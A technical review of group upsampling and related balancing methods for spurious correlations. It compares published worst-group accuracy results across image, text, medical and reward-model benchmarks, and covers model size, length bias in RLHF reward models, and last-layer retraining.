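Without group labels for validation, group upsampling lost 17.2 points, which put it slightly below class upsampling and far below ordinary training with a model selected using those labels. Group labels in the validation set improved ordinary training by 15.6 points. Using them in the training set as well, through group upsampling, added only another 4.9 points.

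Someone who has group labels for training can set some of those examples aside for validation, so group upsampling rarely has to be used without validation group labels. The result matters more to someone deciding what to label. Labelling only the validation set brings most of the benefit and requires far fewer labels, since that set is a quarter of the size of the training set on Waterbirds and about an eighth on CelebA.

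Yang and colleagues found a substitute that needs only class labels: stopping training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. They compared several stopping rules with an ideal one that stops at the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule loses relative to the ideal, averaged over many methods.

| Dataset | Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy | Stopping at the best average accuracy |
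|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| All 12 datasets | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The substitute works less well on CelebA, probably because men make up only 5.7% of the blond training portraits and so have little effect on accuracy for the blond class. These losses come only from stopping at a different point within a run. The losses Idrissi and colleagues report are larger, partly because they also include the effect of choosing the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

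### Why published gains differ

Three papers compared ordinary training with group upsampling on the standard benchmarks. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy without and with upsampling, with the gain in brackets.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 → 88.0 (+24.3) | 85.5 → 87.6 (+2.1) | 69.1 → 77.7 (+8.6) |
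| CelebA | 47.8 → 83.3 (+35.5) | 79.7 → 84.3 (+4.6) | 62.6 → 87.4 (+24.8) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 → 64.8 (−1.6) | 67.6 → 69.6 (+2.0) | 66.8 → 72.3 (+5.5) |
| CivilComments | not tested | 61.3 → 72.0 (+10.7) | 63.7 → 73.3 (+9.6) |

On CelebA, the three results for upsampling vary by about four points, while those for ordinary training vary by 32. The difference between a gain of 4.6 points and one of 35.5 therefore comes almost entirely from differences in the ordinary-training results. On Waterbirds, the results for ordinary training also vary about twice as much as those for upsampling.

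Tuning is the most likely cause. Idrissi and colleagues tried weight decays from 0.0001 to 1, and their five best combinations for ordinary training on CelebA all used 0.1, a strong setting. For image networks with ordinary training, Yang and colleagues searched only over the learning rate and batch size, with 16 random trials. Poor model selection does not explain their lower baselines, because in this comparison they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which makes the figures for every method best cases.

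A gain of more than 20 points on Waterbirds or CelebA therefore comes from comparing upsampling with a lightly tuned baseline. Two to five points is a better estimate against a carefully tuned one. The gain on CivilComments is more consistent, at about ten points in both papers, although Idrissi and colleagues used the version with merged identities and Yang and colleagues used a smaller version that keeps them separate.

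### Medical data and other benchmarks

Yang and colleagues' benchmark extends the comparison to medical data. Its chest X-ray datasets MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert come from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford. The task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any disease, and the attribute is the patient's race and gender combined. CXRMultisite merges the two datasets so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. In MIMICNotes, a small network predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and the attribute is gender. The non-medical MetaShift dataset contains pictures of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

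Yang and colleagues' "ReSample" method appears to balance groups when the attribute is known, although their list of methods describes it as balancing classes. The table gives its results with known attributes, along with two measures of imbalance. The class gap is the share of the largest class minus that of the smallest. Cramér's V measures how strongly label and attribute are associated, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

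| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group upsampling | Gain | Class gap | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | 18.7% | 68.0% | 49.3 | 81 points | 0.01 |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 75.3% | 25.1 | 80 points | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 24.8 | 70 points | 0.31 |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 73.3% | 9.6 | 65 points | 0.19 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 8.6 | 54 points | 0.87 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 72.3% | 5.5 | 0.1 points | 0.25 |
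| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 3.0 | 13 points | 0.41 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 71.9% | 3.0 | 20 points | 0.15 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 97 points | 0.32 |

The figures for MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite come from the paper's tables for each dataset. Its summary table differs from them, listing a worst-group accuracy of 83.1% for ordinary training on MIMICNotes. That can't be right for the same models, because worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average of the two class accuracies, which was 59.9%.

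Except in CXRMultisite, the gain follows the class gap much more closely than it follows the spurious correlation. The five datasets with the largest gains rank in the same order by gain and by class gap. The gains are largest in MIMICNotes and CheXpert, even though the attribute barely predicts the label in either dataset.

Much of the gain on such data comes from predicting the rare class more readily. On MIMICNotes, Yang and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, where a random ranking would score 50%. Ordinary training and upsampling both scored 85.3%, so lowering the threshold for predicting death might have achieved much the same as upsampling. On Waterbirds, upsampling raised this score from 91.0% to 95.2%, so it improved the classifier itself. On CelebA, the score showed almost no change, but it covers all portraits, so an improvement among the few blond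 men would hardly affect it.

Predicting the rare class more readily also produces more false alarms. On CelebA, precision for the blond class (the share of people labeled blond who were blond) was 76% with the ordinary classifier and 64% after upsampling. On CheXpert, precision for the less reliably predicted class fell from 38% to 28%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision across many models and warn that it could matter in medical diagnosis.

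Upsampling can fail when the imbalance is extreme, as it did on CXRMultisite. The ordinary classifier labelled every patient healthy, so its accuracy was zero on both pneumonia groups. The smallest group has only 574 of the 338,134 training X-rays, and group upsampling draws each of them about 147 times per pass. Upsampling hardly changed worst-group accuracy and made the ranking of patients worse. Loss weighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 19.4%, though with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Memorisation of the repeated X-rays would explain why upsampling failed, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate it.

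Upsampling also does little when the training data contain no examples from some of the test groups, as in NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes. Worst-group accuracy there rose only from 37.6% to 40.0%.

### Baselines in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still list group resampling as a baseline, but they often reprint old results. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, propose a method that penalises a network for separating examples of the same class by their spurious attribute. They take their resampling results for Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift from Yang and colleagues.

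The new method's improvement on Waterbirds depends on which resampling result it is compared with. It reached 91.2%, which is 13.5 points above the reprinted 77.7% but only 3.6 points above the 87.6% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained with more tuning. On MetaShift, it was 1.1 points above resampling.

Park and colleagues measured resampling themselves on ColorMNIST, a set of digit images in which colour is correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 30.9% with ordinary training to 72.2% with resampling. Group DRO reached 73.1% and their own method 73.6%, so simple resampling improved accuracy nearly as much as either method.

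In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also take their baseline figures, including those for group-balanced sampling, from earlier papers. They describe their main table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons". Their method reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CivilComments, where the best earlier result in the table was 72.2%. The baselines followed different training protocols, so the 6.5-point lead on CivilComments does not measure the effect of the method alone.

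### Class imbalance and spurious correlation

Group upsampling both equalises the classes and removes the spurious correlation, so its gain can come from either. Idrissi and colleagues' results for class upsampling give a rough estimate of how much each contributes, in points of worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Gain from class upsampling | Further gain from group upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 6.2 | 4.5 |
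| CelebA | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Class upsampling accounts for more than half of the gain on CivilComments and CelebA, which have the largest class imbalances. It contributes little on Waterbirds and almost nothing on MultiNLI, whose classes are equal in size.

Yang and colleagues' results mostly agree. When they balanced only the classes and not the attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert and from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA. It changed by less than one point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. The exception is CivilComments, where class upsampling lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points. The two papers used different versions of that dataset, which may explain the disagreement.

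An experiment on discarding data comes closer to isolating the spurious correlation. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random and group-balanced subsets, each containing 40% of one of ten datasets. They kept the classes as equal as the data allowed, so most of the difference in results should come from the attribute. UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, has three versions. The label is correlated with the background in one, with a nearby object in another, and with both in the third.

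| Dataset | Spurious attribute | Random subset | Group-balanced subset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, both | Background and object | 16.8% | 50.4% | +33.6 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 58.2% | 83.3% | +25.1 |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 62.0% | 84.4% | +22.4 |
| UrbanCars, background | Background | 44.8% | 64.0% | +19.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 58.9% | 71.1% | +12.2 |
| UrbanCars, object | Nearby object | 52.0% | 61.6% | +9.6 |
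| MetaShift | Background | 73.8% | 78.5% | +4.7 |
| MultiNLI | Negation word | 60.5% | 57.6% | −2.9 |
| NICO-spurious | Background | 44.0% | 40.0% | −4.0 |
| CivilComments | Mention of an identity | 77.4% | 72.0% | −5.4 |

The largest gains are now on image datasets built to have a strong spurious correlation. On CivilComments, the gain of about ten points under upsampling becomes a loss. Its random subset already scored 77.4%, close to the 77.6% that LaBonte and colleagues reached by balancing only the classes. So class imbalance seems to be the main problem there, and balancing the identities as well may not help.

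These results have no error bars, so the small differences could be due to chance. The balancing was also incomplete where minority groups were too small. A 40% subset of Waterbirds has 1,918 pictures, but only 240 of them come from the two minority groups. The gain of 25.1 points shows that even partial balancing can help a lot when the correlation is strong.

Large gains from group upsampling therefore tend to occur when the classes are unequal in size, the spurious correlation is strong, or both. CelebA has a rare class and a rare group within that class, and upsampling improved its worst-group accuracy in all three papers. The gain is usually small when both imbalances are mild, as in MetaShift. It is also small or uncertain when one value of the attribute is rare in every class, as in MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across the wider set of methods in their benchmark.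 Those methods consistently helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but did little for rare attribute values.

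## Model size and pretraining

Most of the comparisons so far used one or two standard networks per dataset, such as ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Larger networks usually have higher average accuracy, but they can more easily memorise the few minority examples that rebalancing emphasises. Early experiments suggested that rebalancing therefore fails as models grow, but later experiments with pretrained networks mostly found the opposite.

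### The early finding that size hurts

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) varied the size of networks trained with group loss weighting. On CelebA, they used a ResNet-10, a small image network, and increased its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test portraits. As the width increased, training error fell to zero and average test error fell, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

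One experiment on Waterbirds trained a linear classifier on random projections of features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. Model size was set by the number of projections, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. The best model used 90 projections and had a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Among models large enough to fit the training set, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

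In both experiments, the large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training example from those groups. The argument about memorising minority examples predicts this result. Ordinary training gave poor worst-group error at every model size, and weighting reduced that error in small models but not in large ones.

With group subsetting, the trend reversed, and larger models had lower average error and lower worst-group error. The table gives the results for CelebA.

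| CelebA model | Training data | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, group loss weighting | All | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, group subsetting | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Sagawa and colleagues did not test upsampling in these experiments. The max-margin theory predicts that upsampling would fail in large models, as loss weighting did, if training lasts long enough. As in their simulations, stronger weight decay lowered worst-group error in large models but raised average error somewhat. It had little effect in small models.

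### Pretrained networks of different sizes

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the case where group labels are unknown, so they used ordinary training without balancing. They varied the depth or width of image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of BERT, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The datasets were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks, including the usual hair-colour task. They trained until the networks fitted nearly all the training data and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs to reduce noise.

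Larger pretrained models had steadily lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Networks trained from random weights neither improved nor got worse with size.

This contrast suggests that much of the benefit comes from what larger networks learn in pretraining, not from size itself. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unknown. When the labels are available, they recommend group DRO, which generally did better than ordinary training.

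LaBonte and colleagues added balancing to the comparison. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. The models ranged from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. As in their other experiments, they did not use early stopping.

Larger models had better worst-group accuracy only with suitable class balancing. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 12 points among models that interpolated the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method for the dataset, greater size made no difference or lowered it. The largest declines were on CivilComments, where upsampling and loss weighting also collapse during training.

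The 40-point figure should be interpreted with care. BERT did not interpolate MultiNLI at any model size, and its worst-group accuracy improved greatly with scale. But the classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size, so this improvement did not depend on rebalancing. Part of it probably reflects general ability, since a BERT model with only a few million parameters is likely to do badly on all groups.

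LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing. On Waterbirds, balancing made the gain from size much larger, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy considerably at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did outperform smaller ones on CelebA, so the effect of size also depends on the type of network.

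All of this evidence comes from balancing classes rather than groups. Class balancing leaves the correlation with the background in place, so the larger networks must have improved on Waterbirds for another reason, probably because they recognised birds better. Group upsampling would remove the correlation but repeat minority examples far more often, and a large network might respond differently to that much repetition.

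### Reconciling the results

The 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues came from training that weighted the groups equally, and they used the ResNet-18 only as a frozen source of features for Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues instead describe it as a result about ordinary training of ResNet-18s on unbalanced classes. The difference matters because ordinary training performed poorly at every model size in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The table compares the experiments.

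| Study | Networks | Balancing | Effect of greater size on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Trained from scratch, or random projections of frozen features | Group loss weighting | Falls |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Same | Group subsetting | Rises |
| Pham and colleagues | Trained from scratch | None | No clear change |
| Pham and colleagues | Pretrained | None | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, no clear change on CelebA |
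| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained | Suitable class balancing | Usually rises |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Pretrained | None or unsuitable class balancing | No change or falls |

One explanation is that models can grow in different ways. Adding random projections gives a classifier more capacity to memorise, but no new information about the birds. A larger pretrained network has both more capacity and better features. Pham and colleagues tested both approaches on Waterbirds with ordinary training. Worst-group error stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 random features, but kept falling with larger pretrained networks.

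By the memorisation argument, better features could reverse the trend. If a larger pretrained network's bird features are misleading in only 2% of cases, relying on the bird requires less memorising than relying on the background, which is misleading in 5%. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that with pretraining, the core features may be more informative than the spurious ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they did not test this.

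Interpolation alone therefore does not make large models fail. ConvNeXt-V2 kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA as it grew well past the size needed to fit all the training data. But on CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy fell slightly beyond that point.

The choice of balancing method matters most when a model can easily memorise its training data and the core features are weak, because subsetting then works and loss weighting does not. None of the three studies varied model size under group upsampling, so how upsampling behaves in large pretrained networks has to be inferred from results for the other methods.

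### Answer length in reward models

The largest network in LaBonte and colleagues' study has 101 million parameters, while many language models have billions. The closest evidence at that larger scale comes from *reward models*, which score answers to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. With $r$ as the score, the usual loss for a pair is

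$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the logistic loss with the difference between the two scores as the margin. People choose longer answers somewhat more often, so a reward model can lower its loss by scoring length instead of quality.

The pairs form two groups, one in which the chosen answer is longer and one in which it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) splits its test pairs this way and notes that a length-biased model easily gets high accuracy on the first group. There is no class imbalance to correct, because swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label.

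Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used a form of group subsetting to balance preference data by length for reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-7B. They sorted pairs into many narrow groups by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens (words or parts of words). For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs of the more common kind until the numbers matched.

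The three datasets are WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with vote-based preferences) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic preferences). The last two columns give the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Chosen answer longer | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, balanced |
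|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The imbalance is much weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, yet the ordinary reward models relied heavily on length. A weak cue can have a large influence when the core feature is hard to learn, as it is here, with only 61.5% accuracy on WebGPT. Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but hardly changed it on RLCD. It also lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. On WebGPT, the balanced model was less accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

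Singhal and colleagues examined how the score differences for individual pairs changed during training. Most stayed near zero, and the large ones mostly followed the length rule, including those where the model confidently preferred the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a small set of easy pairs dominates what a reward model learns, which would leave it vulnerable to length bias even after balancing.

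On Stack, language models trained with the balanced reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for those trained with the ordinary one. Simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the answers from the balanced version only 44% of the time. The judges were also language models and may have had their own length biases.

### Worst-group accuracy after length balancing

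Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing procedure on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and reported failure rates for the two groups separately. Converted to accuracies, they are:

| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Length-balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 80.6% | 55.7% |
| Chosen answer not longer | 35.8% | 62.8% |
| All | 62.2% | 59.1% |

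Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points and lowered average accuracy by three. This resembles the trade-off on Waterbirds, although the balanced model was still wrong on more than 40% of the pairs in its weaker group.

Bu and colleagues regard the result as an overcorrection. They argue that length is not simply spurious, because some questions need a long explanation and others a short answer. Their method learns from the prompt how much length should count. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, 63.2%, but its accuracy on the weaker group was about 53%, slightly below that of plain balancing. The better method depends on whether the aim is to predict human preferences or to make length irrelevant.

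Language models trained with the balanced reward model gave answers averaging 125 tokens, less than half the 261 tokens from those trained with the ordinary one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the balanced version's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 45%, and called the rest ties. The balanced version lost most clearly on questions where people had preferred the longer answer.

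Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison of reward models using two other base models. They report rank correlations, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues.

| Base model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3 8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
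| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.04 |

Balancing weakened the link with length and lowered accuracy in all three base models. Between the two Vicuna models, the loss of accuracy grew from 3.2 to 5.7 points, but two sizes without error bars are not enough to establish a trend. The paper gives no accuracies by group for the other two base models, so the effect of size on worst-group accuracy remains unknown.

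Both studies balanced the data by discarding pairs. No controlled test of group upsampling itself on reward models or large language models appears to have been published. Repetition should be a smaller problem for these models than on the image benchmarks, because the length groups are closer in size. To equalise the two groups in WebGPT, upsampling would draw pairs with a shorter chosen answer only about 1.3 times as often as the others, compared with 19 times within each class of Waterbirds. Matching narrow length bins could require higher ratios in some bins.

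### Why balanced preferences can still favour one length

After balancing, length alone no longer predicts the winner, but it may still correlate with real differences in quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two sources of reliance on a spurious feature and points out that collecting more pairs from the same distribution removes neither.

A linear example shows how the second source can cause an overcorrection. Let $\Delta_c$ be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and $\Delta_s$ the winner's length minus the loser's. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of quality and length. After balancing, the average of $\Delta_s$ is zero. If the weights are small, the loss is lowest when the weight on length is proportional to

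$$w_s\propto-\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta_c\Delta_s]\;\mathbb E[\Delta_c]}{\mathbb E[\Delta_c^2]\,\mathbb E[\Delta_s^2]-\mathbb E[\Delta_c\Delta_s]^2}.$$

This is negative if longer winners tend to win by a larger quality margin than shorter winners. The quality feature then predicts the longer winners easily, and a length penalty helps predict the closer cases that shorter answers win. This could explain why the balanced Vicuna-7B model was less accurate when the chosen answer was longer. It also fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that the easy pairs mostly follow the length rule.

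Longer answers may deserve higher scores, so a correlation between score and length is an imperfect measure of bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a stricter test with school mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. An unbiased reward model should not prefer an incorrect answer just because it is verbose. An older model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models penalised it.

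Moya and colleagues add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, to the training data. Training treats each answer as the winner equally often, so the spurious feature does not predict the winner in these pairs. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with a hotel-recommendation task, in which attributes such as a building's age predicted the preferred hotel in training but the rejected one in testing. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen because the model wrongly scored their two answers very differently, and 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. Unlike group balancing, this method requires a reliable way to change the spurious feature without affecting quality.

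### Reweighting individual examples in larger models

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, weighted preference pairs individually rather than by group when training a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They measured bias with RM-Bench, which presents answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the incorrect answer does in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. Easy thus corresponds to groups in which the spurious attribute, style, agrees with the label, and Hard to groups in which it disagrees.

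The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its parameters, and record how the loss on each training pair varies together with the loss on each split.
3. Calculate weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.
4. Train the model again with these weights.

The second step estimates the effect of giving a pair more weight. If the versions with a low loss on that pair also have a low loss on Hard, extra weight on the pair should reduce the Hard loss. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The detailed target has separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

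| Test | Original data | Reweighted, simple target | Reweighted, detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, accuracy on RM-Bench Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. Accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent check because losses on RM-Bench determined the weights. The simple target also sharply lowered accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

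The weights calculated with the 9B model also reduced bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. They worked partly for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. The data therefore seems to largely determine which pairs need more weight. This is the closest existing test of reweighting across model sizes at this scale, but it does not show whether equal group weights would transfer as well.

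Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested another change to the data, RRM, on two sizes of Gemma 2. RRM adds artificial pairs meant to weaken the link between superficial features and preferences. It raised overall accuracy on the first version of RewardBench by similar amounts, 3.1 points for the 2B model and 2.7 points for the 9B model, but lowered accuracy on safety questions by 14 and 9 points, respectively.

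Size alone does not solve the problem in other kinds of large model either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on questions designed to exploit spurious correlations. The best, o4-mini, was right on 51.5% of the artificially generated questions, only about 11 points above chance. Across the models, accuracy was 31 to 50 points higher on questions without such correlations. Fine-tuning on varied examples of spurious correlations improved accuracy on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data. A larger share of these examples increased that gain but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, much as upsampling trades average accuracy for worst-group accuracy.

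*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning language models on data with spurious correlation levels of 10% and 90%. The tasks were artificial versions of mathematics, instruction-following and document-based questions. The stronger correlation often, but not always, lowered performance, and no method was best on every task. A more balanced dataset may therefore help with some tasks and make little difference to others.

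Balancing one attribute can also shift a model's reliance to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward that penalised long answers. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This experiment changed the reward, not the training data, but length balancing also targets only length and could allow the same substitution.

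Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias was removed or shifted to another feature, because the shift appears only in answers from the newly trained language model. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

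## Whether balancing changes the features or only the last layer

Most of a neural network's layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of them. Group balancing could help by producing better features of the bird, or only by giving more weight to bird features that ordinary training already produces. On the standard benchmarks, most of the gain comes from the last layer.

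### Deep feature reweighting

The main evidence is a form of last-layer retraining called *deep feature reweighting*, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It has six steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
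3. Run held-out examples through the frozen layers, record their features, and rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Keep every example in the smallest held-out group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
5. Fit a new linear layer to this balanced subset by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
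6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, each balanced subset contains 532 images. The method needs group labels only for the held-out data, while group DRO needs them for the whole training set as well. The table compares worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
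| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer came within three points of group DRO on MultiNLI and within two points on the other datasets. It lowered average accuracy by less than a point on MultiNLI and by four to five points on the others.

The comparison on Waterbirds slightly favors last-layer retraining, because Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to validation data, which has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Another of their experiments avoids this advantage. They trained the network on the training set without its minority groups, then refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training set. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. Features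 learned without any minority examples were therefore good enough for a robust classifier.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that an ordinarily trained network had already learned the core feature, but its last layer relied too much on the spurious one. They also tested this without any retraining, by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds pictures with plain grey. This raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had hardly harmed the first network's recognition of birds.

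The network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The ideal classifier's log-odds combine independent cues in the same way. When a network adds evidence like this, reducing the weight on the background features doesn't change the evidence from the bird.

Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns in ordinary training, because most experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The pretrained features already capture a lot about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues froze such a network without training it on Waterbirds and fitted only a last layer, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. CelebA is a better test. Frozen ImageNet features gave 73.1% there, while a network that started from random weights and learned only from CelebA reached 85.0% after its last layer was retrained.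 That network must have learned to recognise hair colour from the unbalanced portraits during ordinary training.

### Whether robust training improves the features

If balanced training produced better features, a network trained that way should keep its lead over an ordinarily trained network after both get a new last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with several methods, including group upsampling, and then used deep feature reweighting to give each one a new last layer. The main text describes group upsampling as reweighting the loss, but according to the appendix, the code draws examples from all groups equally often.

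The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer. Most entries are averages over three runs. "Stopped early" means that Izmailov and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose when to stop training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group upsampling, full length | Group upsampling, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
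| Waterbirds | 68.9 → 91.1 | 67.7 → 91.3 | 77.4 → 90.7 | 90.7 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 → 89.4 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 83.7 → 89.8 | 90.6 → 91.1 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 78.8 | 73.5 → 79.3 | 74.7 → 77.0 | 80.4 → 77.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 → 72.6 | 62.0 → 71.6 | not reported | 73.5 → 73.3 |

On Waterbirds, the methods differ by up to 23 points before the last layer is retrained and by less than two points afterwards. After retraining, no method beats ordinary training by more than two points on any of the four datasets. The benefit of training the whole network on upsampled data therefore comes almost entirely from better weights in the last layer.

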